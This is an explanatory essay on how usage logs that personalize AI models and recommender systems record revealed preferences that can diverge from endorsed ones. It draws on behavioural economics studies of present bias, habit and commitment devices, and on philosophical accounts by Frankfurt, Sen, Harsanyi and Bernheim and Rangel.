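# Revealed and Endorsed Preferences in the Usage Logs That Personalize AI Models

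## What usage logs record and what people endorse

A usage log is a record of what a person did with a digital system, such as the links they clicked, how long they watched a video, the prompts they typed to a chatbot, the ratings they gave, and the times they came back. Companies use these logs for personalization, which means changing a system's output for one person based on information about that person. Video sites and social feeds have done this for years, and assistants built on large language models, the programs that write text in reply to a prompt, now do it too. The practice assumes that what people do is a fair guide to what they want. That is often true, but people also repeatedly do things they would rather not do, and a system fitted to their logs will help them do more of those things as well.

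A hypothetical student in a first calculus course uses an assistant for her problem sets. She opens it at about eleven at night from Monday to Friday. On four of those nights she pastes in a problem and asks for the finished solution. On Wednesday she has more time, so she asks only where her own attempt went wrong. On Sunday afternoon, while planning her week, she tells the assistant that hints would be better than answers. At eleven on Monday night she asks for a finished solution again.

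The log of that week contains her prompts with their times, the text of each reply, a thumbs-up on two of the solutions, and her return the following Monday. It also contains the Sunday sentence, as one more line of text. An engineer who counted requests would find that those for finished answers outnumbered the rest four to one. The log does not record which alternatives she noticed, and the assistant may have a tutoring mode that she never found. It also does not record how tired she was, or her regret during Friday's quiz, when she could not redo a step she had copied out the night before. Even the thumbs-up is ambiguous, since it may mean that the solution was right or only that it came quickly.

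The case is plausible. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes nearly the same one, in which a developer who personalizes a model on inferred signals may end up with a model that complies. A model built to support learning might instead offer scaffolded hints, which give just enough help for the next step.

### Revealed, stated and endorsed preference

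A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose or did, while a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. Writers on AI assistants often use other terms for this distinction. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, separates explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which developers infer from behavior and context. Ratings don't fit neatly into either category, since the log stores them as events but users give them as opinions, and researchers classify them both ways.

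An endorsed preference is one that a person approves of having and of seeing satisfied, after informed and unhurried reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes Richard Arneson's account of a similar idea, "ideally considered preferences", which are the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The entry adds that there is no easy way to work out what those preferences would be. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast for online feeds. They define revealed preferences as the choices people make among the options they notice, and considered preferences as the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Theories of reflective approval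 differ on how much idealizing to allow, but under all of them a click alone does not count as approval.

A person's revealed, stated and endorsed preferences can all differ. The student's revealed preference is for finished answers, though she says she wants hints. If a tutor carefully reviewed with her how each kind of help had affected her quiz results, then asked what she wanted from the assistant, she might choose hints first, a full worked solution after she has made an honest attempt, and finished text when the task is only to format a lab report. That combination, which she had never asked for or acted on before, would be her endorsed preference, or as near to it as anyone is likely to get.

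The student's Sunday remark came closer to her endorsed preference than the log did, but it was inaccurate too. She said "hints" partly because that is what a good student says, and she had never tried working from hints with an hour left before a deadline. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), stated preferences have two general weaknesses: people may not report them honestly, and the phrasing of the question can sway the answer. So a stated preference is evidence of an endorsed one, but it can be poor evidence. If the tutor's hour went as described, though, her late-night requests for calculus solutions to copy are a disavowed habit, a regular pattern of behavior that the person does not endorse.

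### Samuelson's idea and its conditions

The notion that choices reveal preferences comes from economics, where it began as an attempt to remove psychology from the subject. As Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, a history of consumer theory, economists of the 1870s explained demand by utility, which they understood as feelings of pleasure and pain. By the 1930s they had reduced this to a ranking of better and worse, but the ranking was still a mental state. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that utility, once discredited as a psychological concept, could explain behavior only circularly, and he proposed to build the theory on choices themselves. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle. If a shopper buys the bundle of goods *x* at prices *p*, and another bundle *y* would have cost no more (*p·y*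 ≤ *p·x*), she has revealed that she prefers *x* to *y*. The weak axiom of revealed preference adds a consistency test. If she has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*, she should not reveal one for *y* over *x* on another occasion. Most economists never fully followed Samuelson in doing without mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the habit of inferring preferences from choices persisted.

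The student seems to fail the consistency test, because on Wednesday she chose feedback when she could have had a finished answer, and on Thursday she did the reverse. If she had asked for finished answers on all five nights, she would have passed the test but been no happier during the quiz. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a choice reflects what someone wants. The person's tastes must also stay the same between the choice and when someone acts on it. She must know her options and what they lead to, and she must be paying attention, because otherwise she hasn't made a choice that can be interpreted.

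Sometimes these conditions hold. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She knows both flavors and is paying close attention, so ice cream parlors should cater to her. Their other examples come from retirement saving, where the conditions fail. Some workers put all their savings into their own employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rated that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the choice reflects a mistaken belief as well as any taste for risk.

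It is even clearer that people often don't pay attention to their choices. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Neither range measures the share of employees who wanted to save, because many of them had kept the default. The same doubt applies to an assistant that gives complete solutions by default. A student who pastes in a bare problem and receives a full solution has accepted a default that somebody else set, but will appear satisfied in the log.

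The student's change in taste between Sunday afternoon and Monday night looks like present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now.

### Why system makers rely on logs anyway

System makers know at least some of this, but they still have good reasons to use logs. Logs build up as people use a system, at little cost and without interrupting anyone. They are also hard to fake. Someone can easily tell a survey that they like documentaries, but they would have to spend evenings watching them to give the same impression in a log.

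Recommender systems, the software that picks what to show each user in a feed, get much worse without continuous usage logging. In the standard design that Lazar and colleagues describe, the system infers what an item is like from how large numbers of people react to it, and what a user is like by comparing that user's record with other people's. It then predicts which items will score highest on a measure made up largely of engagement, the measurable use of an item or service, such as clicks, replies, viewing time or session length.

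Logs also tend to predict behavior better than answers do. Franklin and colleagues, who count ratings as stated preferences, write that the industry has largely abandoned recommenders built on ratings because they predicted users' behavior less accurately. Ellis and Huang (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Each person then made 13 new choices. An agent given only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. An agent given just two past choices predicted as well as the one given the instructions.

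Most of the difference seems to arise because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions instead, the instructions worked about as well as the choice data. Results also varied between people, with choices doing better for about half of them, instructions doing better for about a quarter, and the rest tied. When asked to pick the agent that should act for them, people chose the better one about as often as they would have by guessing.

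The difference of three percentage points is small, and it matters less than how the agents were scored. Both were scored on whether they matched what the person went on to choose. That is a sensible measure for lotteries, where few people have habits they regret, but it would be a strange one for the student. An assistant that predicts she will ask for a finished answer on Monday at eleven will be right, but its maker still won't know whether getting one is better for her. The industry's verdict on ratings has the same problem, because testing predictions against the next log entry favors those based on earlier entries.

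Some statements of preference are also more informative than others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI response, including factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who said a quality mattered a lot did not give higher ratings to responses that scored well on a text measure of it, though they did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Features not covered by the survey, such as length and formatting, tracked the ratings at least as closely as the text measures did. Concrete remarks were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that a developer would probably learn more from a request for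 "hints, not answers" than from a high score for "educational" on a settings page.

A short log is also of little use when the task is open-ended. Participants in that dataset had a median of six conversations each, from which Chen and colleagues could estimate individual tastes only poorly. Adding personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone pooled together improved it by 1.11. Two choices were enough in the lottery experiment probably because lotteries, unlike written answers, differ in only a few ways.

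### The host and the potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a simple example of how a log can mislead. A party guest sits down next to a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. The guest might love chips and want more, or might be hoping, even while reaching for the last few, that the host will move the bowl. A host who takes the eating as proof that the guest wants more may make things worse by refilling it.

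The host in this story means well, yet good intentions are not enough in a model by Kleinberg and colleagues either. Their platform is designed only to serve the user's welfare, but it still goes wrong because it can observe only engagement. Companies that profit from people's time may deserve some of the blame for bad feeds, but the model shows that a feed can go bad without a profit motive. The model treats the user as two selves, an impulsive one that takes the next item because it is there and a forward-looking one that has some idea of when to stop, and it counts the second self's preferences as the person's own. If the impulsive self played no part, longer sessions would mean happier users and the platform could safely aim for them. When it does play a part, a longer session can mean either that the content got better or that it got harder to put down.

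A party host can also serve only the chips in the cupboard, whereas a platform can search an enormous stock of content for whatever people find hardest to leave, and an assistant writes each reply afresh. An assistant that had learned from the student's week could start giving the full solution before she asked for it. Exchanges like Wednesday's would then become rarer in the log, mostly because of the assistant's behavior.

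Logs are still useful. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of a refill, and Kleinberg and colleagues are clear that a sensible host would neither treat all food like chips nor ban chips from the party. People also differ, since some cannot stop eating nuts and others have no trouble with them. Much of the student's log is like the salad, because it records habits she would endorse if asked. She writes to the assistant in Spanish, cuts its explanations to half their length, and keeps correcting its notation to match her lecturer's. An assistant that ignored these patterns would annoy her.

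A student may endorse some of her requests for finished answers and not others. On Thursday, she copied out a solution without following it. On Friday, she had already solved the problem on paper and wanted a solution to check her work against, which her tutor would have approved of. She typed the same words both nights, so the two requests look alike in the log.

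## Why people act against what they endorse

When the student asks for a finished solution on Monday night, she still remembers what she said on Sunday, and nothing has happened since to make hints seem worse. Researchers have studied several possible causes. Finishing the problem may matter more to her at eleven at night than it did the day before. She may be repeating what she did last week, without thinking much about how tonight's shortcut affects Thursday's problem set. Or she may be trying to keep up with classmates who all hand in flawless work. These causes can produce identical entries in a usage log, but they call for different remedies, and no change to her own assistant will fix the problem if the cause is pressure to keep up with her classmates.

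### Present bias

Economists often model present bias with two numbers, β (beta) and δ (delta). Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give the formula for what a series of benefits is worth to a person today:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the benefit she gets now, *u*₁ is the benefit one day later, and so on. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience. If δ is 0.9, each further day of waiting takes a tenth off a benefit's value. Beta (β) is an extra discount on all later benefits, and it is the same whether they are a day or a year away. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

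Suppose someone is lying in bed with her phone, with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. Scrolling is worth 6 to her tonight, and a good night's sleep is worth 10 tomorrow. Tonight she compares 6 with 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she scrolls. If she had chosen a day earlier, the values of 6 and 10 would have been the same, but both benefits would have been in the future. She would have compared 0.5 × 6 = 3 with 0.5 × 10 = 5 and chosen sleep.

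Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. Suppose instead that β is 1 and δ is 0.5. Tonight she again compares 6 with 5 and scrolls. A day earlier she would have compared 3 with 2.5 and planned to scroll. She gives tomorrow much less weight than today, but her choice matches her plan, so her log is a fair guide to what she would have said in advance.

The formula also helps identify which choices in a log may go against what the user endorses, because beta can reverse a choice only when one option's benefit comes sooner than the other's. It can reverse the student's choice between a solution tonight and understanding by Friday, but not her preference for replies in Spanish, since a reply in either language reaches her at the same moment.

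### Choosing food and films for now and for later

To observe a reversal, a researcher has to offer the same person the same options twice, once in advance and once when the person is about to consume one. Read and van Leeuwen told 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam that they would each get a free snack in a week, and asked them to pick fruit or something less healthy, such as crisps or a chocolate bar. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Many people felt they ought to take what they had first picked, but the researchers told them they could have anything. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit now took junk food, while about five of the 101 who had picked junk food switched to fruit.

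The direction of the switches matters more than their number. People who were choosing carelessly, or who wanted something different that day, would have switched in both directions.

The experiment also showed that advance choices depend on how people feel when they make them. Some participants made their first choice right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. Among those who knew their snack would arrive after lunch, 44% of the hungry ones picked junk food, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. So the student's state on Sunday afternoon, when she is rested and has no deadline, isn't neutral either.

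A larger Dutch experiment found the same asymmetry, but a much smaller share of people switched. In *Discrepancy between snack choice intentions and behavior* (2008), 49% of 585 office employees intended to take a healthy snack a week later. According to Medical Xpress (2008), 27% of those employees took a candy bar or a waffle instead, while over 90% of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack took one. The Amsterdam figure may be so high partly because the researchers there deliberately released people from their first choice.

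Films give similar results. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose from 24 videos, including highbrow films such as *Schindler's List* and lowbrow ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. When picking for the same night, 66% chose a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. Most of the drop came with the first delay, as one would expect if people give special weight to the present.

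Outside the laboratory, the effect looks smaller. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by mail. Its customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted, held up to three discs at once, and paid no late fees. They therefore ordered films to watch later, then chose which disc to play on the night. The researchers had volunteers rate 500 films on how much people should watch them and how much people want to, then used the ratings to estimate scores for the whole catalogue.

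Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 DVDs, and the same customer tended to keep worthier films longer than less worthy ones. Customers would keep an Oscar-winning wartime documentary about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was the worthier film, compared with 11.3% when it was the less worthy one.

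That difference of two percentage points is probably an underestimate, because in some pairs the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived. Even so, most of these reversals must have had some other cause, such as a film's length or who else was watching. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming the lowbrow ones its algorithm recommends. The Quickflix data can't support such a strong claim, because they show a modest tendency and come from a different company's postal rental service.

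Customers also put off worthy films for less time as they gained experience with the service. Milkman and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning about their own present bias, since customers with a good reason to put off documentaries would have kept doing so.

People can sincerely want to do something they keep putting off. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives the example of a co-author who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The co-author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

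More recent experiments have mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2019) found substantial differences between advance and immediate choices in two programs that delivered groceries to people's homes. Cheung et al. (2020) tested 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. The students chose 4.2% more food and 7% more money for the earlier date when deciding on that day than when deciding in advance. Some other careful studies have found no present bias for money. Cheung et al. suggest this may be because those studies' participants were better off and had fewer problems with self-control.

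The way an experiment is run may also affect how much present bias it finds. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days ahead or just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the workers knew that their decision would take effect. Experimenters often collect several choices and carry out only one, drawn at random, so they may have been underestimating the bias. The student's situation is closer to that of the workers who knew their decision would take effect, because if she asks for a solution she will have it within seconds.

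### Habit and inattention

Present bias can explain a single late night. When the pattern lasts for months, habit is probably involved too, meaning that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Economists model this with a stock of past use, *s*, which grows with each period's use, *x*, and fades at a steady rate: *s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ), where ρ (rho) is the share that carries over. A larger stock makes the next hour of use more appealing.

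In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit and self-control problems in one experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time over three weeks.

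The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, people in the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal once the money stopped. Morewedge and colleagues cite a similar result, in which people who had accepted money to leave Facebook for four weeks used it 22% less afterward.

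A habit's persistence alone doesn't show that people disapprove of it. If the student worked from hints for a month, she would probably find them easier to use, and she might be glad to have the habit. But habit does make a lapse more harmful, because each solution she copies leaves her with less practice for the next problem and makes copying more tempting the next night.

People may understand how habits work and still not act on that knowledge. Allcott and colleagues told participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid to use certain apps less. Anyone who took habit into account would have started cutting down right away, because that would make it easier to earn the money later. The participants understood habit well enough to predict quite accurately that the payments' effect would continue after the payments ended. Yet during the wait they cut their use by about five minutes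 a day, roughly 12% of what the researchers' model implies for people who act on that understanding. Even that reduction came mostly in the first half of the wait, when it would have helped least.

So they knew about the habit but behaved as though they had forgotten it. A survey would have trouble detecting this inattention, because people answer correctly when asked. The student could probably explain on Sunday why copying Tuesday's solution makes Thursday's problem harder, but doesn't think of it at eleven at night.

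Participants were also slightly too optimistic about their future use. Those who received no payments or other help underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just shown them their recent average.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

In the other half of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people set them in advance, away from the temptation. Over 12 weeks, participants who had the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six kinds of app. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone.

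The researchers then used a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. They assumed that the limits had removed all temptation, which gives a direct effect of 22 minutes a day. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, which lowers use tomorrow and weakens the habit further. Once habits have fully adjusted, the estimated total reduction is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of the time participants had been spending on those apps. That is about a seventh of the 333 minutes a day they used their phones.

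The 31% figure depends on modeling assumptions, including the steady rate at which habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and in the surveys they were guided through setting limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population made the estimate larger. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, add that short videos have become much more common since the study, so the amount of unwanted use may have changed.

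People also differ widely from the average. For 22% of participants, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day, while for 13% they added more than 100. A company that used the average to cut everyone's recorded interest in its videos by a third would be wrong about most of its users.

People who overuse a product may still be better off with it than without it. Paying participants to cut down raised their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a modest gain that came mainly from better concentration. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, and they stress that people can use social media more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. Similarly, the student wants to keep her assistant but use it differently.

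### Social traps

Some people use an app deliberately and in moderation but still wish it didn't exist. They use it because everyone else does.

Suppose a week in which nobody has a certain app is worth 0 to a college student. A week in which she and all her friends use it is worth −3, because it takes up her evenings. A week in which she alone stays off it is worth −20, because she misses every invitation. She would have to be paid at least 17 to quit alone, but she would pay up to 3 to have the app disappear for everyone. A researcher who asked only how much she would need to be paid to quit would conclude that she values the app highly.

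Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern in experiments on TikTok and Instagram that gave college students real incentives to answer truthfully. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the students benefited from both platforms. When the researchers also counted the harm the platforms do to people who stay off them, they found a net loss. In the working-paper version, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

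This evidence comes from college students, whose friends are likely to be on the same few apps, so the trap may be weaker for other people. Allcott and colleagues point out that newer platforms depend less on users knowing one another and more on videos from strangers, which could also weaken the trap. But the trap can combine with habit. If one person's overuse makes it harder for friends to stay away, those friends will use the app more and form habits of their own.

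A time limit would not help the college student in the example, because it would take her from −3 to −20. She needs other people to stop at the same time. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that more than 145,000 families have joined, tries to arrange this for smartphones. Parents pledge not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade and school have signed.

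The calculus student might be in a similar trap. If her course is graded on a curve and her classmates submit polished solutions from their own assistants, working from hints could lower her grade. She might then endorse a course in which nobody copies but still reasonably ask for finished answers in the one she is taking.

### What a commitment device shows

The participants who limited their own app use were using a commitment device, something a person adopts now to restrict what they can do later. Wanting such a device is better evidence that someone disavows a habit than complaining about the habit is, because people can complain without giving anything up. More than half of the participants in *Digital Addiction* said they used their phones too much, but some may have said so only because it sounds respectable.

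In the beta-delta model, a person's willingness to pay to restrict her own later choices suggests that she expects to act against her current preference. A day ahead, the woman with the phone values sleep at 5 and scrolling at 3. If she expects to give in tomorrow night, she should be willing to pay up to 2 today to have the phone locked away. If her β were 1, she would expect to do tomorrow whatever she prefers today, so a lock would be worth nothing to her and could be a nuisance if she needed the phone for something unexpected.

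Allcott and colleagues had participants choose between keeping the limit tool for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money, and carried out the choices of a small random group. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool. About 58% were willing to give up some money, and 20% more than $10. In the final weeks of the study, after the last survey, 78% still had limits that would have restricted their original use.

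Even paying for a limit doesn't prove that someone has a self-control problem. Carrera and colleagues argued in 2021 that people sometimes accept commitment devices by mistake or to please the researcher. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the earlier criticism concerned a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits also tended to show other signs of a self-control problem, such as saying they wanted to cut down. This is a fairly good answer, though the surveys had encouraged people to set limits.

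People who decline limits are harder to interpret. Before the experiment, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in limits, and 42% thought they used their phones the right amount. Some of them were surely content. But after researchers gave people the tool and guided them through it, 89% set a limit that would have reduced their use, so some of those who first showed no interest may simply never have seriously considered the idea. Others may wrongly expect to resist temptation without help, want to stay reachable, or be stuck in a social trap. Low use of a screen-time menu is therefore not enough for a company to infer that its users endorse their habits.

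People who set limits didn't always stick to them. The limits would have cut participants' original use by about 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Sometimes they were probably giving in to the temptation the limit was meant to curb, but at other times they may have had a good reason, such as a friend who needed to talk. In some versions of the experiment, people had to wait two, five or 20 minutes for an extension. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues reason that if temptation fades within minutes, a person who still wants more time after the wait is more likely to have a good reason. They consider the right length of delay an open question.

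The brief also proposes a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would want to restrict the addictive ones and keep the others. A button that reveals the full solution with one tap could be either. The student might ask on Sunday to have it hidden until she has attempted the problem, while a classmate who uses it only to check finished work might want to keep it.

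Some reversals are real changes of mind. Suppose the student tried hints for two weeks, found them too vague for this course, and stopped asking for them even on Sundays. Her requests for finished answers would then reflect something she had learned. But if every Sunday she planned to use hints and every Monday she abandoned the plan, a change of mind would be a poor explanation, because she would have to change it back each weekend. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether her Sunday preference should prevail in that case.

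## Whose judgement counts as endorsement

One way to settle the conflict between the student's Sunday plan and her Monday request is to ask which desire she wants to act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on this kind of question in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to get a finished solution, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a handout for philosophy students, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that leads to action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug.

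Frankfurt also compared three addicts who have the same craving and take the same drug. The first hates the addiction and wants the desire to stay clean to win. The second, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. The third is glad to be addicted. Similarly, three students could paste the same problem into an assistant at the same time of night, one wishing she would stop doing this, one with no opinion and one content. Their usage logs would be identical, but only the first student would disavow the habit.

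This standard is appealing because the student herself rejects the desire she acts on, so no one else has to judge what is good for her. But it doesn't specify when her judgement counts. If at eleven on Monday she fully endorses her wish to finish and go to bed, and on Sunday she fully endorses her wish for hints, Frankfurt's definitions alone don't determine which volition an assistant should follow.

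In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed something more detailed, a ranking of rankings. Suppose the student can get a hint, feedback on her own attempt, or a finished solution. She could prefer these in six different orders, and she can also rank the orders themselves. She might think it best to prefer feedback, then hints, then finished solutions, and next best to prefer hints, then feedback, then finished solutions. The order that her requests suggest, with finished solutions first, might come near the bottom. Sen was mainly interested in morality, and wanted to describe people whose choices, personal welfare and moral views each give a different ordering of the same actions. With a ranking of rankings, the student can say that some changes in her tastes would be better than none, even if she never comes to like feedback best.

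### Harsanyi's true preferences

Neither of these theories requires the higher judgement to be well informed. The economist John Harsanyi added that requirement in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also thought that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, and he reconciled the two views by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behavior and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible and a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, when someone wants something that is bad for her, the want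 conflicts with her own deeper preferences.

Harsanyi defends his view partly by arguing that the alternatives do worse. People often care about results more than feelings, so hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, leaves out some of what they want. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. A hedonist could judge the student's requests by how they make her feel, but she may want to understand calculus even if it never makes her any happier.

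The student's careful review with her tutor would nearly meet Harsanyi's conditions. The idea of an endorsed preference combines conditions like these with Frankfurt's idea that a person approves of the desire itself.

But nobody observes a person in Harsanyi's ideal state, and he conceded that reliable information about other people's true preferences is even harder to get than information about their manifest ones. He also thought that other people should give no weight to some true preferences. If the student wanted flawless homework purely to spite a rival, Harsanyi would exclude that wish, however carefully she had reasoned about it.

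### A rule that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a standard that does not depend on guessing what lies behind a choice. They describe each choice by the options available and by its ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice, the default or the way the options are presented. These conditions may affect what a person picks, but an adviser acting for her would not count them as relevant. Option *x* is better than option *y*, written *x P\* y*, if, in all the situations that count, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

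Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule can never rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, however erratic the person's choices are. They also prove that it ranks more pairs of options than any other criterion that never overrules a choice. The rule ranks Spanish above English for the student, because she picks Spanish on both weeknights and Sundays. It ranks neither hints nor finished solutions above the other, because she chooses hints on Sunday and finished solutions on Monday.

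A system maker could remove the conflict by treating "hints chosen on Sunday" and "hints chosen on Monday" as two different goods, but Bernheim and Rangel object that this would make the student's choices useless as guidance. Once an adviser decides for her, the option becomes "hints chosen by the adviser", which she has never accepted or turned down. They suggest separating conditions of experience, which stay the same whoever decides, from conditions of choice, which do not. The color of a car is a condition of experience, and they put hunger in the same category. The student's tiredness while she works through a problem should belong there too. Her Sunday choice therefore conflicts directly with Monday's only if it also concerns working from hints at eleven at night when she is tired, and a remark about hints in general is less specific than that.

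The conflict also depends on how much is at stake. The woman in bed with her phone gave up her plan to sleep when sleep was worth 10 and scrolling 6, because her extra discount on later benefits (β = 0.5) cut the value of sleep to 5. If sleep had been worth 14, she would have chosen it that night too, by 7 to 6, and the rule would rank sleep higher. Similarly, the student might choose hints even on Monday if Friday's quiz mattered enough to her.

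The rule can rank fewer options over long periods. When every possible way of making the choice counts, a plan must still beat its rival after its later benefits are multiplied by an extra β for each day of delay, because a person can drift away from a plan one day at a time. With β at 0.95, a benefit 30 days away would count for only about a fifth of its value. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their rule may then be able to rank options in cases of short-term procrastination but not in retirement saving.

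To rank the student's options, someone has to exclude either Sunday or Monday from the situations that count. One could argue for excluding Monday because she judges better at a distance from the temptation, or for excluding Sunday because from there she can't properly appreciate how much finishing will matter. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", so whoever makes the exclusion needs a separate argument for it.

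They readily accept one such argument, that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. The student's weeknight requests are similarly suspect if she has never found the assistant's tutoring mode, or if she doesn't think of Friday's quiz when she asks, like the phone users who understood habit but behaved as though they had forgotten it. But if she remembers the quiz and still wants to go to bed, this argument gives no reason to disregard what she asked for on Monday.

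Counting doesn't settle the question either. Her log contains four requests for finished solutions and only one Sunday remark. But she might prefer hints for a given Monday on every day before it, in which case most of her judgements would favour hints. Bernheim and Rangel point out that there are many ways to count situations, and that a rare situation may be the best one for making decisions.

### Whether a consistent self lies underneath

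Harsanyi's test assumes that ideal reflection would lead to a definite preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it often would not. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and then try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug and were asked about selling it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Neither figure has to be the mistaken one, even though the gap seems irrational.

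Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a second customer, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized steering people's choices by changing how options are presented ("nudges"), judge a decision by what the person would have chosen under roughly those conditions. By that standard, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really wants.

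But SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever dish is at the front. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may have no formula for weighing them. If he takes the dish in front, he hasn't made an error of reasoning. Even if a theorist insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, and SuperReasoner adopted one arbitrarily, that would not show that Joe had it all along.

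Infante and colleagues conclude that these economists picture a human being as a perfectly consistent agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economists use psychology to explain the faults, but not to explain how the inner agent arrives at complete and consistent preferences. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't explain this either, because there is no obvious reason to expect slow thinking to produce such preferences by itself.

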